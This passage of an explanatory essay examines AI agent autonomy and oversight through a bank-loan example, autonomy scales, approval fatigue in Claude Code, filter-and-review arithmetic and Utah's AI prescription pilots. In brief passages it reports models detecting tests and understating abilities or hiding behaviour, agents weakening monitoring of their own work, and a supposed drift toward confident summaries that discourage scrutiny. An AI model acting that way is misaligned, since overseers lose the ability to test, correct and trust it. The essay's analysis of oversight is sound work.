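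| Possible harm: the model scores mortgages instead of small loans | The model predicts equally well, and an officer confirms every refusal |

Even a system with limited capabilities can act alone. Australia's Robodebt process did little more than average people's incomes, yet it produced debts automatically. But Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

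How much harm a system can do depends largely on what it can access. An agent that can use only a calculator may do little damage even if it runs all day without supervision, while an agent with access to a bank's payment system can do serious damage with a single transfer, even if it asks permission for most transfers.

Some researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and co-authors on which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they become more capable. This is compatible with the view that a company chooses how autonomous its system is, because greater capability gives the company more levels to choose from.

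### Two rules that link autonomy to oversight

Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight* restates a rule from the 2019 guidelines that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more it needs "extensive testing and stricter governance". The expert group did not want a human involved in every decision because it considered this impossible or undesirable in many cases.

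Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

Article 14(3) demands stronger oversight as a system becomes more autonomous, even though greater autonomy means that people supervise fewer of its steps. Both are possible if oversight can take forms other than approving each step. When the officers stop confirming refusals, the provider and the bank can add an alarm for unusual refusal rates, a delay before letters go out, better logs and a reliable stop function.

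The guidelines allow testing to compensate for weak oversight, but Article 14 requires oversight of a high-risk system however thoroughly the provider has tested it. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it usually doesn't apply to an agent that books trips or writes software. Neither the guidelines nor Article 14 specifies how much testing or supervision is enough.

### Whether testing can replace supervision

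An engineer can test Ana's scoring model on every plausible combination of inputs because the model is a simple sum. But no test of the formula would reveal that the bank's record of her debts is out of date.

AI agents are much harder to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. For example, an agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, and testers can try only a tiny sample.

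If an agent completes n independent test actions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 such tests, the agent could still fail once per 1,000 actions on average, or twice a day if it takes 2,000 actions a day. After 60,000 tests, it could still fail once every ten days.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. But some models can tell when someone is testing them, and may then understate their abilities or conceal unwanted behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

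Testing can replace human approval of each step when the task is narrow and conditions are stable, but someone still has to notice when conditions change. Even a supervised agent needs testing, because it may do irreversible harm before anyone reacts.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to connect oversight with autonomy. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it attempt tasks alone, then give it increasing help from a standby user until it reached the required success rate.

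This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, which may differ from how much supervision it needs to avoid harm. For example, an agent could complete every test task while deleting files that someone else needed.

### Scales of autonomy

According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank drew up the first version of the ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it needs the human's approval to act, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

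A single number for a system's autonomy can hide differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Ana's bank has fully automated the collection of account data and the calculation of scores, but an officer completes the decision. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do; the officer, for example, used to assess applicants and now checks a score.

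Feng and colleagues designed their scale for AI agents and defined each level by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works alongside the agent and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
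| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

An agent writing a report might ask a consultant what the report should contain, whereas it would choose a format itself and ask an approver only for a yes or no.

The bank could build its lending system in at least three ways:

| Version | Ten-level scale | User's role |
|---|---|---|
| An officer opens each file, looks at the model's recommendation and decides | 4 | Operator |
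| An agent gathers documents, compares debts with account records and drafts decisions, and an officer must approve each refusal | 5 | Approver |
| The same agent sends its decisions itself, and a manager reads the log and can switch it off | 7 | Observer |

Ana might be better off with the second version, even though it is more autonomous, because the agent could find the payment that cleared her old debt. The levels also describe a system's design, which can differ from how people work with it. An officer with three minutes per file and a target of 97% agreement is an operator by design but works much like an approver.

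Both scales classify a system by the role of its users, who in this case are the bank's staff. Ana receives a letter in all three versions, and she could not tell from the level whether the bank will listen to her if she objects. A complete description of the system would therefore also have to include her rights.

### The argument against full autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts these five roles and demands stricter governance at each higher level. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to stop before the top. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people have set in advance. Their argument has four steps:

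1. The more control people cede to a system, the greater the risks to people.
2. A system that can create and run any code may override the controls its developers gave it.
3. Semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify the additional risk, so nobody should develop it.

To support the first step, the researchers reviewed agent products and earlier research and considered how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and security. An early mistake can spread through the later steps of a task. An outsider who hijacks an agent gains access to everything the agent can reach, which may include its user's bank account. The researchers also found that some benefits, such as efficiency, grow with autonomy. Their case that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but they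 did not measure how steeply it rises.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The case is good evidence against letting one computer launch a war, but it supports independent checks as much as human judgment, because people found the error using independent data.

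Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, make up for human errors, or lead to an artificial general intelligence that could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This seems right for these benefits, since none of them obviously requires that people be unable to intervene.

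Feng and colleagues defend the observer level on more practical grounds. People can sometimes make an agent's results worse by intervening, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow. An agent may also run in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and even at this level the observer has an emergency off-switch.

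Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "fully autonomous". A coding agent in a sealed test environment may write and run its own code without asking anyone, which makes its user an observer. It still stays within limits that people set, so it is not what Mitchell and colleagues want to rule out. Their argument is strong against systems that nobody can confine or stop, but weaker against an agent that works without step-by-step approval, because approval reduces risk only if the person giving it pays attention.

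### Why approval becomes automatic

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, where people who have seen enough prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that people were careless.

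An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company has an interest in these results, because customers get more out of an agent that runs longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at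 random, so other differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain why attention fades. People handle routine decisions with quick, habitual judgment and find it hard to switch to careful analysis mid-task. An agent's user is also supposed to supervise work they want finished, and each prompt delays it. Prompts are also rarely informative. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who sees 50 prompts a day will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days.

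People are more critical when an agent asks them a question they can answer. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A user may not know whether a command is safe but can usually tell whether a plan is what they wanted. This favours asking less often, about larger units of work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly suggest that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, with separate approval for consequential actions.

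Experienced users seem to shift from approving an AI agent's actions to monitoring them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. More interruptions do not prove that they catch more errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that careless approval could also create a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The researchers present this as a risk and have not shown that it happens. Developers could guard against it by having fresh reviewers check a sample of the approved actions before training on them.

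### How many actions people can review

Suppose the bank's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as requesting documents, changing records and sending letters. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours a day, or more than eight hours each for two people doing nothing else.

The bank could instead have software filter the actions and send only suspicious ones to a person. If the filter flags 70% of the harmful actions and reviewers stop 80% of those, together they stop 56% of all harmful actions (0.7 × 0.8).

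To compare this with other arrangements, suppose that ten of the 2,000 actions are harmful and that the filter flags 100 actions, seven of them harmful. Reviewers spend three minutes on each flagged action. Reviewers who have to check every action catch 14% of the harmful ones, about the same share as Anthropic's testers caught.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful actions prevented, out of ten |
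|---|---|---|
| People review every action | 16.7 hours | 1.4 |
| People review only flagged actions | 5 hours | 5.6 |
| The filter blocks every flagged action itself | None | 7, but it also blocks 93 harmless actions |
| People review flagged actions, and the agent lacks the permissions behind half of the harmful ones | About 5 hours | 7.8 |

In the second arrangement, even perfect reviewers would stop only seven of the ten harmful actions, because the filter misses the other three. With the original reviewers and a filter that flagged 90% of harmful actions, the bank would stop 7.2.

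Taking away permissions helps most in this example because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If the agent does not need to change customers' addresses, the bank should not let it. The Singapore Consensus lists this as the principle of "least privilege", alongside human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent.

Even the last arrangement lets about two harmful actions through each day, so it matters whether the bank can undo them. The bank can correct a mistaken letter the next morning but may never recover a payment to a fraudster, so a person should approve large payments to new recipients even if the filter does not flag them. In 2026, some AI agents weakened the monitoring of their own work, so the bank should keep its filter, logs and stop function where the agent cannot change them.

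### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The Singapore Consensus describes a move towards "autonomy earned through demonstrated performance". The US state of Utah is trying this in medicine. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the possible harm.

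Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the physician starts as an approver and ends up close to an observer, while the system's capability and the treatments it can prescribe may not change. Each step toward less oversight should therefore depend on how the system has performed with earlier patients.

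A few hundred prescriptions without a serious error are weak evidence of safety by themselves. After 100, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. The first 100 patients may also include nobody who is pregnant, in which case they wouldn't show whether the system avoids prescribing acne creams that are unsuitable during pregnancy, as some common ones are.

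Agreement between the physician and the AI is also hard to interpret. Utah had already started a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. That result is reassuring if the other 9% involved missing paperwork, but alarming if they involved dangerous drug combinations. The sample was small and the company's own physicians reviewed it, although the state has begun an independent review.

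The state could ask for different evidence at each step:

| Before this step | Evidence that should permit it |
|---|---|
| Physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance | Independent physicians assess patients before seeing the AI's choice, and dangerous disagreements stay below a limit set beforehand |
| Physicians check only a sample | Later reviews find few serious errors, and follow-up covers side effects as well as patients the AI turned away |
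| The company changes the model or adds treatments | New tests, and a return to an earlier stage until the results are in |

The size of the weekly sample matters too. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a wrong one, while a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. With small samples, reviewers can therefore go weeks without seeing an error. Patients' complaints and pharmacists' queries may reveal a problem sooner.

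The renewal pilot follows a similar plan with larger numbers. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This answered the concern about current patients, but not about what happens once physicians stop reviewing every refill.

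Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is strongest where a mistake does permanent damage, because a later review comes too late. It is less persuasive for a cream that irritates the skin. Experience with approval prompts also suggests that a physician who confirms thousands of similar prescriptions may stop reading them, so carefully reviewing a good sample could reveal more than glancing at each one.

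Utah has kept some safeguards that do not depend on a physician's attention. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the acne pilot to twelve months, requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service. This liability gives the company a financial reason to keep looking for errors after the physicians have become less involved.

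### Whose autonomy grows

A patient who chooses to delegate to an AI instead of waiting for a doctor's appointment may gain some control over their life. Ana could likewise have an agent compare 30 lenders overnight, a job that would take her a week.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a person should be able to delegate a bounded task to an agent, see how it used that authority, intervene while it works and contest the result afterwards. Ana might let her agent request quotes from any lender and apply to three, but never sign a contract. She could read a log of what it told each lender and stop it if it began to exaggerate her income.

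Limits on single actions may not be enough. If Ana allows purchases of up to 50 euros without her approval, an agent can make 40 of them and spend 2,000 euros without breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do. A monthly budget would solve the problem for money, but a budget for personal data is harder to set, because a few harmless facts sent to different lenders can reveal a great deal once someone combines them.

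The bank also delegates when it lets an agent decide on loans. This gives the bank more freedom in how it uses its staff, but Ana has not chosen the arrangement and cannot set its limits. She can switch off her own agent whenever she wants, but not the bank's, so the more the bank lets its agent do alone, the more she depends on her right to contest its decisions.
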